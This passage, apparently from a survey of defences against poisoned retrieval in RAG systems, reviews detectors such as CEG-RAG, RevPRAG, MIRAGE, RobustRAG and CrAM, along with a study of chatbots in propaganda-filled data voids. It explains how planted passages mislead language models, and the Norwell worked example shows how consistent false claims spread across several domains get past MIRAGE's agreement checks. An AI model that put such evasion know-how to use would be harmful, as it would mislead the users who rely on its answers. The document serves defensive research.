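Here d is the difference between a passage's two ranks, and n is the number of passages in both lists. If a search with a planted passage returned the same five results with only the top two swapped, ρ would be 0.9. A search with a genuine passage might put the original first to fifth results in places 3, 4, 1, 5 and 2, which gives a ρ of −0.1. The method cut PoisonedRAG's success by up to 54% and added less than a second on average. But any passage whose vector is nearly the same as the question's will produce nearly the same ranking, so a high ρ may just mean the passage answers the question directly.

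Researchers disagree about which position in the embedding space is suspicious. Giri and colleagues' Evaluation Agent flags passages far from the centre of the batch, whereas clustering filters flag passages that lie close together. If three of five passages were planted near-copies, the centre would lie close to them and the two honest passages would look like the outliers.

### Signals inside the models

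A neural network computes its output through many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. These can contain information that the final output leaves out, so several researchers have trained classifiers on them to recognise planted text.

*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from a reranker, a second, slower model that many systems use to re-sort the retriever's results. This type of reranker, a cross-encoder, reads the question and the passage together instead of comparing two separate vectors, so its activations reflect how the passage relates to the question.

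Moradi and colleagues' system, CEG-RAG, uses multi-instance learning, in which a classifier learns to identify bad items from labels that may mark only whether a set contains one. CEG-RAG can judge the whole set of passages and also point to the suspicious ones, which it replaces with others so that the generator still gets the same amount of text. On three sets of questions, it detected more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of planted passages, with a false positive rate the researchers call very low. Attack success fell by an average of 89%. The signal comes from the reranker, so an operator could use this method with a commercial generator whose activations they can't see. The tests covered only one type of attack.

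*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the generator's activations. It records them in every layer at the last word of the prompt, then gives them the label of the closest labelled example. Across five small models and three sets of questions, it detected between 97.0% and 99.9% of poisoned answers, with false positive rates between 0.1% and 7.0%. It did about as well when only one of the five passages was planted, a case where clustering fails.

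A model computes these activations before it writes its first word, so an operator could in principle stop the answer. RevPRAG doesn't identify the passage responsible, though, so the operator wouldn't know which one to remove. It also needs labelled attacks for training and full access to the generator.

It's also unclear what RevPRAG has learned to detect. Its training data always paired accurate passages with correct answers, and planted text with the attacker's false answers. A classifier could separate the two by recognising planted text or by recognising that the language model is about to contradict its own training. Adding honest but mistaken documents, such as the clinic leaflet with the misprinted dose, would help tell these explanations apart. If RevPRAG flagged the leaflet, it would be detecting something closer to error than to planting, which might be more useful.

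In *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, Levi (2026) tried a method that learns only from sound passages and so needs no labelled attacks. For each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, he had Llama 3.1 8B summarise up to ten different selections of five sound passages. Then he replaced one, two or three of the five with planted texts and tested whether the new summary was an outlier. The test used three signals: the model's last-layer activations, the vector of the summary, and TokenSAR, a measure of how uncertain the model was about the words it chose.

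TokenSAR detected 2,010 of the 2,496 cases with planted text (80.5%), and the other two signals caught no additional cases. Levi concludes that the signals partly complement one another, but these counts don't support that. Detection was no better when the model answered the question instead of writing a summary, so a defender might be able to screen documents without knowing which question an attacker is targeting.

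Levi didn't measure false positives, which makes the 80.5% hard to interpret. The test for the activations and summary vectors may also be biased towards flagging. It measures how far a new summary lies from the centre of the reference summaries, but those summaries helped set the centre. With ten references that vary independently, a new summary of sound passages would typically lie about 11% farther from the centre than the references do. Levi calls the study preliminary and plans to measure false positives with more data.

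| Detector | What it judges | Share caught | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard filter | Each passage | 92–96% | 3–10% |
| TrustRAG, as Cheng and colleagues measured it | Each passage | 92–98% | 55–69% |
| CEG-RAG | The set, then each passage | Over 85% of sets, over 88.4% of passages | "Very low" |
| Levi's outlier test | The set | 80.5% | Not measured |
| RevPRAG | The answer | 97.0–99.9% | 0.1–7.0% |

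The RAGuard and TrustRAG figures are for PoisonedRAG texts. TrustRAG's false positive rate is higher under this attack than without one. The rows don't form a ranking, because flagging one passage in a set is a different task from flagging an answer.

### Honest text that looks planted

Legitimate documents can also be near-identical. Forty local newspapers may print a health ministry's warning almost word for word, and press releases and news agency reports are often copied the same way. The copies' vectors form a tight cluster, and a filter that deleted the whole cluster could leave the generator with only a blog that contradicts the ministry. Keeping one copy would be safer, because it stops repetition from swaying the answer without requiring the system to determine why the copies exist. If the copies were planted, another check would still need to catch the one false passage that remains.

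Similarity to the question is ambiguous in the same way. A hospital might give a page the heading "Does a humidifier help a child's cough?" because parents type exactly that. The similarity test would count this against the page, although the parent wants a direct answer. On a subject few people have written about, the only good page could also have the vector closest to the question.

The tests give little evidence of how often such mistakes would happen on the open web. RAGuard, TrustRAG, CEG-RAG, RevPRAG and Levi's method were tested on standard question sets, mostly short factual questions with one right answer. The planted texts came from research attacks, whereas the Pravda network's articles are written as news and spread over many sites. Planted text that reads naturally leaves weaker traces, so results on research attacks probably overstate what these detectors would catch.

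### False text with nothing to find

Suppose a retired doctor sincerely believes that moist air cures croup and writes a clear, original article about it. The article would probably pass all of these tests, because its words are ordinary, it has no near-copies, and the doctor didn't write it to target a retriever. Kumar and Sahaym explicitly say that their tests don't address fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources.

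Documents planted to be retrieved can also be accurate. A charity, for example, might publish several similar pages so that chatbots will find its accurate advice on croup. A detector could correctly flag the pages as planted, but deleting them would make the answer worse. Provenance records, which RAGShield uses, can help establish where a document came from, but they can't establish whether it is true either.

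## Checking whether retrieved documents agree

The retired doctor's article about croup would pass any test of its wording. But if the retriever also returned two clinical reviews that found no benefit from moist air, a detector could detect the contradiction by comparing the documents. This method requires no trusted collection of evidence or examples of past attacks, but it does require a reason for favoring the documents that agree over the one that contradicts them.

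### Why agreement can be evidence

The usual reason is statistical. True claims tend to recur across independent sources, while false ones vary, so a claim that several sources share is more likely to be true. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, state this argument precisely for sources that disagree about simple facts, such as who wrote a book. Their version has three premises:

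- Each source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one.
- A question has one true answer but many false ones, and sources that are wrong spread evenly across them.
- The sources reach their answers independently.

If two sources have accuracies A₁ and A₂, and there are n possible false answers, then

P(both give the true answer) = A₁ × A₂

P(both give the same false answer) = (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n

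Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time and there are ten false answers. They both give the true answer with probability 0.49 and the same false answer with probability 0.009. So when they agree, they are right 98% of the time (0.49/0.499).

The first premise is easy to meet on most subjects. If a question has ten possible false answers, a source needs to be right only a little more than one time in eleven. But a site that publishes falsehoods on purpose can fall short of even that rate on the subjects it lies about.

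The second premise fails for yes-or-no questions, which have only one false answer. Two sources that agree on whether a humidifier helps a cough would be right 84% of the time, not 98%. A common misconception has a similar effect, because most of the wrong sources will give the same wrong answer.

Web pages often break the third premise because their authors copy from one another. If the second source takes 80% of its answers from the first, the probability that they share a false answer rises from 0.009 to 0.24. When they agree, they are right only 73% of the time, so the second source adds almost nothing to the first.

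### When copies outvote the truth

Dong and colleagues illustrate how copying can mislead a majority vote, using five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Among the first three sources, the majority is right about four researchers, and there is a three-way tie on the fifth. The other two sources copy from the third, and one of them adds an error. When all five sources are counted, the majority is wrong about three of the five researchers.

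Shared mistakes can reveal copying. In the example with 70% accuracy, a shared false answer is about 27 times as likely if one source copies from the other as if they are independent. A shared true answer is only 1.3 times as likely, since accurate sources agree anyway. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) makes the same point about common false values. But finding the copies requires knowing which answers are false, which in turn requires knowing which sources are copies. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between the two. Their program starts with all sources rated equally accurate, estimates which sources copy from which, counts the votes again with copies discounted, revises each source's accuracy, and repeats until the estimates settle.

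One test compared ways of choosing between conflicting sources, using the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 books. The results were checked against the covers of 100 of the books. A simple majority vote was right for 71 of the 100. Weighting the shops by accuracy raised this to 79, discounting copies instead raised it to 83, and a version that did both and also gave credit for similar lists reached 89. A vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right for just 58, so being widely copied isn't evidence that a source is reliable.

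The method needs more data than a retrieval system usually has for one question. Dong and colleagues looked for copying only between shops that had at least ten books in common, whereas five passages about croup may share only one claim. An operator could look for copying across the whole corpus in advance, but some forms are harder to find. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) mentions sources that all copy from the same place and sources that copy through a chain, while the bookshop method models only direct copying. A campaign's new websites may have no recorded errors in common. If they fill their pages with accurate news from elsewhere, most of the claims they have in common will be true, and shared true claims are weak evidence of copying.

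### How MIRAGE compares claims

*MIRAGE*, published in July 2026, applies the agreement argument to retrieved text. It states that correct claims are often consistent across sources, while false ones contradict each other.

MIRAGE retrieves 20 passages, splits them into sentences and treats each sentence as a claim. It records which passage and web domain each claim came from, along with the passage's retrieval score divided by the highest score in the batch. Then it looks for pairs of claims from different passages that share enough words:

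overlap = words in both claims / words in the shorter claim

MIRAGE sends a pair of claims to an NLI model only if their word overlap meets a threshold of 0.62. "The Norwell charge began in 2021" and "The Norwell charge began in 2019" share five of six words, an overlap of 0.83, so the model compares them. In a sample of 30 queries with half the passages corrupted, this filter cut the average number of pairs from 971 to 38. However, it misses agreement between claims that are worded differently. "Drivers first paid to enter Norwell in the spring after the election" shares only three of the first claim's six words, so MIRAGE would never compare the two.

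The NLI model estimates the probability that one claim supports the other and the probability that it contradicts it. MIRAGE turns these into two weights:

support weight = max(0, 2 × P(support) − 1)

contradiction weight = P(contradiction)

A support probability of 0.5 therefore gives a weight of zero, while a contradiction probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5. MIRAGE counts a pair as a support link or a contradiction link, depending on which weight is larger, and ignores pairs that are neutral or too uncertain. The NLI model matched the combined labels of two human checkers on 91% of 150 pairs. But it correctly identified only 71% of the pairs they labelled unsupported, so some of the agreement it finds isn't real.

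MIRAGE also looks for evidence against the eight claims with the highest retrieval scores. It searches for each claim together with words such as "myth", "false" and "retraction", and retrieves up to three more passages. If one of them contradicts the claim, the claim gets a contradiction link to itself, which counts against keeping it. This search uses the same retriever as before, so if someone has filled the corpus with misleading documents, it may just return more of them.

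Each claim c then gets a score:

s(c) = ln(1 + number of supporting claims) + 0.5 × domain trust + 0.3 × relative retrieval score

A fixed list sets domain trust at 0.9 for Wikipedia, 0.8 for government and university sites, 0.5 for ordinary .com sites and 0.2 for forums. The first supporting claim adds 0.69 to the score, while moving from the least to the most trusted kind of domain adds only 0.35. The developers chose these weights so that agreement would matter more than reputation. But the supporting claim only has to come from a different passage, so two pages of the same website can support each other.

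Finally, MIRAGE looks for the set of claims S with the highest total:

F(S) = sum of s(c) for the claims in S + sum of (support weight − contradiction weight) for the links within S

Trying every possible set of claims would take too long, so MIRAGE starts with all of them and removes one at a time, as long as each removal raises F. This greedy pruning is fast but can miss the best set.

A gate then decides whether to use the remaining claims at all. It has two tests:

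contradiction links / all links ≤ 0.98

number of different domains among the remaining claims ≥ 2

If the claims pass both tests, the generator receives only those claims, under the heading "Verified claims", and must cite them. If they fail either test, the generator gets no documents and must answer from what it learned in training and state its uncertainty.

Every claim has a positive score, so removing a claim that nothing contradicts would always lower F. If a blog invents the detail that the Norwell charge paid for the mayor's car, and no other passage mentions the car, the invention reaches the generator as "verified". This leniency makes sense because many true details also appear in only one document. In the developers' worked example, about Alan Turing, a true sentence about his model of computation is kept without any support.

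### Three websites and a date

In an invented example of the pruning, a user asks when the Norwell charge began. The council's government site and a newspaper's .com site give the correct year, 2021, and a .com blog gives 2019. For simplicity, all three claims have a relative retrieval score of 1. The support link has a weight of 0.90, and each contradiction link 0.95.

The council's claim scores 0.69 for the newspaper's support, 0.40 for the council's own domain and 0.30 for retrieval, for a total of 1.39. The newspaper's claim scores 1.24, and the blog's claim, which has no support, scores 0.55.

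In a second invented example, the newspaper page is missing, and one group runs two .com sites that both give the year as 2019. Contradictions and agreement have the same weights as before. The council's claim now has no support and scores 0.70, while each false claim scores 1.24.

| Claims kept | F with two true claims and one false | F with one true claim and two false |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.19 | 2.19 |
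| The council's claim and one that contradicts it | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The two claims that agree | 3.54 | 3.39 |

In the first example, MIRAGE removes the blog's claim, and the generator gives the right date. In the second, it removes the council's claim. The two false claims don't contradict each other and come from two domains, so they pass the gate, and the generator receives only the false date.

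The true claim would be dropped even if the council's site had the maximum trust rating of 1. The claim would then score 0.80, but keeping it would add two contradictions with a combined weight of 1.90.

Finding counter-evidence would not change the outcome either. Suppose MIRAGE found the newspaper article, and each false claim got a contradiction link to itself with a weight of 0.95. The total for the two false claims would fall to 1.49, still more than the 0.70 for the council's claim alone. The remaining set would have two contradiction links and one support link. Contradictions would therefore make up 0.67 of the links, below the limit of 0.98, and the set would still pass the gate. To exceed that limit, contradictions must outnumber agreements by more than 49 to 1.

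### What the tests found

The developers tested MIRAGE on 766 questions from four sets that call for long answers: FAVA, LongFact, Biography and AlpacaFact. They collected passages from Google results, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in four ways:

- *Unambiguous* corruption changes one fact. A sample passage moves the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva.
- *Conflicting* corruption reverses or contradicts a key statement. In the sample, the signing of the UN Charter moves from San Francisco in 1945 to Los Angeles in 1950.
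- *Misleading* corruption is meant to keep some true statements but select or frame them so that a reader draws the wrong conclusion.
- *Fabricated* corruption adds invented details, such as a third yacht in America's Cup races.

They scored each answer by splitting it into claims and checking these against a separate web search. The score rewards an answer for having a high share of supported claims and for having enough of them. These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini, with the share of queries that passed the gate:

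| Retrieved passages | Plain RAG | MIRAGE | Queries that passed the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87.2% |
| Half corrupted | 53.9 | 83.4 | 48.6% |
| All corrupted | 39.9 | 78.0 | 0% |

With no documents at all, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.9. The four other models, all fairly small, showed the same pattern.

The apparent recovery in the last row came entirely from the model's memory, because no query passed the gate. The two-point lead over answering without documents probably comes from the prompt, because MIRAGE's fallback prompt includes an instruction to avoid speculation and the ordinary no-document prompt doesn't. The developers acknowledge this difference. Refusing bad documents is still useful, but only when the model can already answer correctly without them, as it usually could in these tests. With GPT-4o-mini, none of the ten rival defences scored as well on corrupted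 passages as the model did with no documents. If the question were about last week's news, a model with its search blocked would have little information to answer from.

The results with half the passages corrupted are better evidence that comparing claims works. When the developers removed the gate's tests, MIRAGE still scored 69.6, nearly 16 points more than plain RAG. Some of that gain may come from the prompt, which includes an instruction to stop if the claims are insufficient or conflict. Without the gate, the score on fully corrupted passages was only 47.7.

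It isn't clear why the gate blocked every fully corrupted query. The domain test seems to have blocked most of them, since removing it lowered the score in that setting from 78.0 to 57.3, while removing the contradiction test lowered it only to 74.2. But the original passages came from ordinary web results, which normally span many sites. In a sample of 30 fully corrupted queries, an average of 41 out of 51 claims survived pruning, and they seem unlikely to have all come from a single domain.

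One possible explanation is that the rewritten passages lost their web addresses. MIRAGE assigns every passage without an address to a domain called "unknown", so 20 such passages would count as one domain, and the gate would block them regardless of their content. The paper doesn't specify whether the addresses survived the rewriting. Missing addresses can't be the whole explanation, because removing the contradiction test would then have made no difference. The code is public, so someone could settle this by rerunning the experiment with the original addresses attached.

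### Would a real campaign contradict itself?

GPT-4o-mini rewrote each passage without seeing the others. If three passages gave the date of the UN Charter, it might change the date to 1950 in one and 1947 in another, and keep the date in the third but invent a committee. The errors would then contradict one another. The agreement argument depends on false claims doing this, so the test builds in the premise that most needs testing.

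Someone who wants a chatbot to give a particular false answer has good reason to keep that answer consistent and to repeat it across many sites, as the Pravda network does. Such documents would look like the second Norwell example. In a data void, there might not even be a true claim for MIRAGE to remove. Separately corrupted passages almost certainly contradict each other more than a campaign's documents would, so the scores probably overstate how well MIRAGE would handle a campaign.

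The developers acknowledge that coordinated misinformation may look trustworthy to their system, and they list this problem as future work. A simple test would be to rewrite half the passages to make the same false claim, attribute them to several domains, and measure how often the claim appears in the answer.

They also say that the system can miss paraphrases and misleading omissions. The test can't show how often it misses omissions, because the instructions for every kind of corruption required at least one changed fact. The published sample of "misleading" text, about the hacker Kevin Mitnick, changes his prison term from five years to three and the year of his death from 2023 to 2022. Jim Justice's post, by contrast, was accurate about credit card debt but left out incomes. Other documents would confirm its trillion-dollar figure, so MIRAGE would give the claim a higher score.

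Documents can also contradict each other for innocent reasons, such as an outdated page or a difference of opinion. Even when the passages were clean, the gate blocked 12.8% of queries, discarding sound evidence.

### Reading each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that uses agreement in a way that allows a mathematical guarantee. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a planted passage can't affect its answers from the others. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

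For a multiple-choice question, combining the answers means taking a vote. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages and an attacker controls one, which displaces the lowest-ranked sound passage. Of the nine sound passages left, six lead to answer A, two to answer B, and one to no answer. The planted passage can add only one vote to B, so A wins by at least six to three whatever it contains. A is guaranteed to win whenever its lead over the runner-up among the sound passages is greater than the number of planted passages.

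Written answers need another step because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer from the keywords alone. Under the researchers' settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least two of ten usable answers. A single planted passage therefore can't introduce a new keyword, but two planted passages that agree can.

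With one planted passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. These figures are minimums that hold against any attack. Against two known attacks, a small Mistral model using keywords answered 72% of the questions in one short-answer set correctly, about the same as without an attack. The guarantee covers fewer questions as the number of planted passages rises, and none when five in ten are planted. Xiang and colleagues argue that this limit is unavoidable, because even a person relying only on the passages couldn't find the truth unless the useful, sound ones outnumbered the planted ones.

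This explains RobustRAG's low score in *MIRAGE*, where it averaged 49.8 with half the passages corrupted, less than plain RAG. Its guarantee no longer held at that level of corruption, and unlike MIRAGE it couldn't discard all the documents. Later work on the same approach has mostly used easier conditions. By default, *PRA-RAG* (2026) plants one of the eight retrieved texts (20%, rounded down). *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) assumes that a majority of the documents don't contradict each other. When no such majority exists, it favours the highest-ranked documents, which an attacker may have written to rank high.

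Having models read documents separately matters more than how many models read them. In *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (2026), several copies of a model answer from the same documents, and the most common answer wins. The paper argues that the majority will probably be right even if the documents mislead one or two copies. That would follow if the copies made independent mistakes, but a document that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *TriShieldRAG*, which used models from three different companies. When planted text dominated the passages, agreement among the models reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded about 99% of the time.

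Even RobustRAG, which has the model read each document separately, doesn't ensure that the documents' sources are independent. If three websites have copied the same press release, it will count them as three votes.

### More than one right answer

A majority vote among documents also goes wrong when a question has several correct answers. A system asked when Michael Jordan was born might retrieve two pages about the basketball player, born in 1963, and one about the professor of the same name, born in 1956. The vote would reject the professor's page even though it is accurate.

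Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, designed MADAM-RAG for such cases. It gives each document to a separate copy of a language model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. An aggregator then summarises the answers and the reasons for them. The agents see this summary and can defend or change their answers, for up to three rounds. In the example, the aggregator should keep both 1963 and 1956, because they belong to different people, and discard 1998, which was planted.

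The agents in MADAM-RAG are independent only in the first round. After that, each has read a summary of what the others wrote, so late agreement is weaker evidence than early agreement. The aggregator uses the model's judgement instead of a fixed count to decide which answers are compatible and which are false. This makes MADAM-RAG more flexible than RobustRAG, but it comes with no guarantee.

To test MADAM-RAG, Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions with one to three correct answers each. Some answers have more supporting documents than others, and some questions also come with false or irrelevant documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and none of the false ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 34.4% with MADAM-RAG and 32.6% with all the documents in one prompt, so MADAM-RAG's debate helped only slightly. The gain was larger on a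 dataset with misinformation but no ambiguity, where the score rose from 27.3% to 43.1%.

One MADAM-RAG experiment resembles a misinformation campaign more closely than any of the MIRAGE tests. It used 200 questions with two right answers, each supported by a single document, and added one to three documents promoting a wrong answer. As the number of false documents grew, the score for putting all the documents in one prompt fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, but it beat the alternatives no matter how many false documents were added.

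## Rating the source instead of the text

Counting documents fails when the false ones outnumber the true ones. In the second Norwell example, the system chose a wrong date because two websites gave it and only the council's site gave the right one, though the council surely knows when its own charge began. A system that gave the council's site enough extra weight would have kept the right date. MIRAGE's domain ratings were too weak to do that, but other systems rely on source ratings much more heavily.

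A source rating also works on a claim so new that nobody has published evidence against it. The operator can prepare the rating in advance, so looking it up takes almost no time.

### Where ratings come from

The simplest rating is a block list of web domains. The software drops every search result from a listed domain. Publishers can get around the list by moving their content to other domains. According to GlobeNewswire's *The consequences are extremely serious* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tried to reach EU-sanctioned Russian media through the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries. The providers effectively blocked fewer than a quarter of the attempts. A chatbot's operator can enforce its own list much better than the providers did, but it still needs to know which domains to block, and ISD found dozens linked to the sanctioned outlets. Even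 a complete list of those domains wouldn't have covered VKontakte, where Mistral's assistant found Sputnik's material.

Organisations such as NewsGuard employ people to rate whole outlets. NewsGuard's analysts give each site up to 100 points across nine criteria, including whether it repeatedly publishes false content, whether it corrects errors and whether it discloses its owner. An operator can block sites below a chosen score or pass the score to the language model. But rating sites by hand is slow, so most websites have no rating.

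A language model can score documents much faster. If it sees only the text, it judges how plausible the text sounds, and the MISBELIEF experiments showed how far fabricated evidence can raise that judgement. To rate the source, the model also has to know who published the document.

The last kind of rating comes from a provenance record, which shows who added a document to a collection and who has changed it since. Such ratings work better for a company's or government's own files than for the open web, where few publishers sign their pages.

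### Training a model to use credibility labels

Several systems keep a poorly rated document and try to reduce its influence on the answer, because the rating may be wrong and the document may contain a detail that no other document has.

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, write "high", "medium" or "low" credibility next to each passage in the prompt. Their method, credibility-aware generation (CAG), trains the generator to take account of these labels. In their tests, the label could depend on a passage's relevance R and its source's reliability S, each on a scale from 1 to 3, and on its age T:

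adjusted relevance = max(R − floor(T / age limit), 1)

credibility = min(adjusted relevance, S)

Floor means rounding down to a whole number. Suppose the age limit is one year, and a two-year-old government page with an old passport fee scores 3 for both relevance and reliability. Its adjusted relevance falls to 1, so its label is "low" even though the source is reliable. That label is sensible for a question about today's fee. But the formula also gives "low" to a reliable page that is off the subject, so the label doesn't show the generator what is wrong with a passage.

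Pan and colleagues collected about 15,000 training examples, with labels that a retriever had assigned by relevance. They gave GPT-3.5 the correct answers and had it write explanations that referred to the labels. They then trained smaller models to write similar explanations.

One of their tests used 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes, each paired with a real article and fake ones that supported a wrong option. Mistral 7B Instruct chose the right option 20.4% of the time without labels and 31.5% with them, while a version of Mistral 7B trained with CAG reached 61.3%. Adding labels without training lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 43.0% to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

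Training made the models pay more attention to the labels. But Pan and colleagues knew which articles were fake and rated their sources accordingly. Deleting every article with a low source rating would have left only the real one, so 61.3% is an unimpressive score for a system with perfect ratings.

### Lowering a document's attention

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, adjust the generator's internal calculations instead of training it. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that control how much each word's processing draws on the words before it. Each head gives those earlier words weights that add up to 1. CrAM multiplies the weights on a passage by that passage's rescaled credibility score, then adjusts all the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

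rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Suppose three passages have scores of 9, 5 and 1, which are rescaled to 1, 0.5 and 0. If an attention head gives the passages total weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and the question 0.1, multiplying the passage weights by the rescaled scores gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0, while the question stays at 0.1. Dividing all four by their sum gives 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the third passage, which had the most weight, now has none in that head.

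Changing every head makes the answers worse, so CrAM changes only the ones that most influence wrong answers. To find them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions with one false document each, adjusted one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the false answer fell. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B answered 64.4% of questions correctly when they changed only the selected heads and 51.5% when they changed all of them.

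Those results used ideal scores, which were 10 for each document from Wikipedia and 1 for each false document. Without CrAM, adding one false document to four sound ones lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 36.8%. With scores from GPT-3.5 instead of ideal ones, CrAM reached 62.2%. Deleting documents that GPT-3.5 scored below a threshold gave only 57.7%, which supports reducing a document's influence rather than removing it.

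The test documents may have made it too easy for the model to recover the right answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, CrAM scored higher with the false document (36.9%) than the ordinary system did with only sound ones (33.1%). Deng and colleagues suggest that some false documents helped because they mentioned the right answer while denying it, as in a claim that the first Nobel physics laureate was "not Roentgen, but Einstein". A false document that never mentioned Röntgen would not help the model in this way.

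CrAM's rescaling also causes problems when all the documents are good. Scores of 10, 9 and 8 become 1, 0.5 and 0, so a good document with a score of 8 loses all its weight in the selected heads. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides by zero and the system needs a separate rule. Operators can use CrAM only with a model whose attention weights they can change, which rules out most commercial models.

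### What imperfect scores cost

In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) score individual facts instead of whole documents. They designed their system for questions that require several facts, such as "Which cartoon character, created in 1934, did Walt Disney let the University of Oregon use as its mascot?" One Wikipedia document says the deal was for Donald Duck, another says he was created in 1934, and a planted document says the deal was for Mickey Mouse.

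ReliableRAG splits each document into triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Donald Duck, creation year, 1934). A language model scores each triple's credibility from what it learned in training. The system then ranks the triples by

reliability = 0.4 × similarity to the question + 0.6 × credibility

where both presumably have to be on the same scale, although the model gives credibility scores from 0 to 10. A second model chooses a triple from the top of the ranking, then another to follow it, until it has enough to answer. The system tries several such chains and keeps those in which the model was most confident of its choices. The generator receives either the triples in these chains or the documents they came from.

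Jiang and colleagues ran the tests first with ideal scores, where each Wikipedia document got 10 and each false one got 1, and then with scores from a model called GLM-4-Flash. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave exactly the right answer on HotpotQA with one false document per question:

| Method | Ideal scores | Model's scores | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores written in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% | 9.9 |
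| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% | 17.4 |
| ReliableRAG, giving the generator triples | 53.4% | 40.3% | 13.1 |
| ReliableRAG, giving the generator documents | 55.1% | 32.3% | 22.8 |

Without scores, Llama 3 8B was right 19.3% of the time, so even imperfect scores helped a lot. They were still much less useful than ideal ones. Averaged over three question sets and three generators, the triple version of ReliableRAG fell from 43.0% with ideal scores to 30.3% with the model's. The document version did best with ideal scores and worst with the model's, probably because one wrongly trusted triple brings back its whole document, including any false statements.

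The ideal scores were in effect source ratings, because they depended only on whether a document came from Wikipedia, whereas GLM-4-Flash had to judge the content. The gap between the two therefore also shows how much a perfect source rating would add to a judgement of plausibility, at least in a test where Wikipedia is always right and the other source is always wrong.

Scoring smaller pieces of text didn't make GLM-4-Flash's ratings more accurate. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sound item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.86 for documents and 0.67 for triples. The second figure may understate accuracy on triples, because a true statement taken from a false document counted as false.

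A better rater improves accuracy. In a simpler version of ReliableRAG that skips the chains, HotpotQA accuracy was 47.5% with ideal scores, 34.4% with scores from GLM-4-Flash and 41.3% with scores from Qwen3.5-35B, so the larger model recovered about half the accuracy lost with GLM-4-Flash.

The results also cast doubt on CrAM's advantage. With scores from GLM-4-Flash, writing the scores in the prompt beat CrAM in seven of the nine combinations of generator and question set, whereas Deng and colleagues had found CrAM better every time. However, Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their questions needed facts from several documents. Both papers used only small generators, and a current model may respond better to a score in its prompt.

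### Blocking sites in a data void

Some data voids close within days, once journalists cover a breaking story. An invented event can leave one open for much longer because journalists have nothing to report. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), by researchers from Manchester and Bern, mainly blames such voids, not manipulation. Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025) argues that propagandists exploit the voids, and both can be true.

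The sources that fill a void can differ between languages. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) asked several models the same political questions in Russian and English. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian answers but none of the matching English ones, though the models may not have used those results. An operator who built a block list from English searches alone could miss such sites.

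The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) is a British non-profit company that rates news sites. In October 2026 it published a study of how Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large answer questions in data voids. GDI looked for topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered, then wrote questions about them. One question was "Did Russia take control of Volnoye in Ukraine?" According to GDI, Russia had not.

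Each model gave 128 answers to questions about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%, but often with a warning:

| Among answers that repeated the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Presented it as true | 28% | 48% |

Claude stated the claim as fact in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. The questions were chosen because reliable coverage was missing, so the rates would be lower for ordinary questions.

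GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating that Russia had taken the village. If GDI ran every question eight times, the 128 answers covered only 16 questions, which is a narrow basis for comparing two models.

GDI also tested excluding a list of 191 sites from Claude's searches as a possible remedy. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for 1 of the 34 matching answers with it. But the list made no measurable difference to how often Claude agreed with the claim, which it did in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other.

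GDI acknowledges that this sample is too small to show a difference. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on that nine-point gap would be about 22 percentage points, so the list could have had a large effect that the test missed. If some answers came from repeated runs of the same question, the result would be even less certain. The test does show that software can keep listed sites out of the search results.

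A claim can easily remain available after its source is blocked. The same claim may appear on a site that isn't on the block list, or in a reputable newspaper that reports what the Russian defence ministry said. The user's question may also contain it. In a data void, removing the sites that support a claim doesn't produce a document that contradicts it. GDI never saw Mistral read TASS, RT or Sputnik, the main Russian state outlets, yet Mistral presented claims as true more often than Claude, which did read them.

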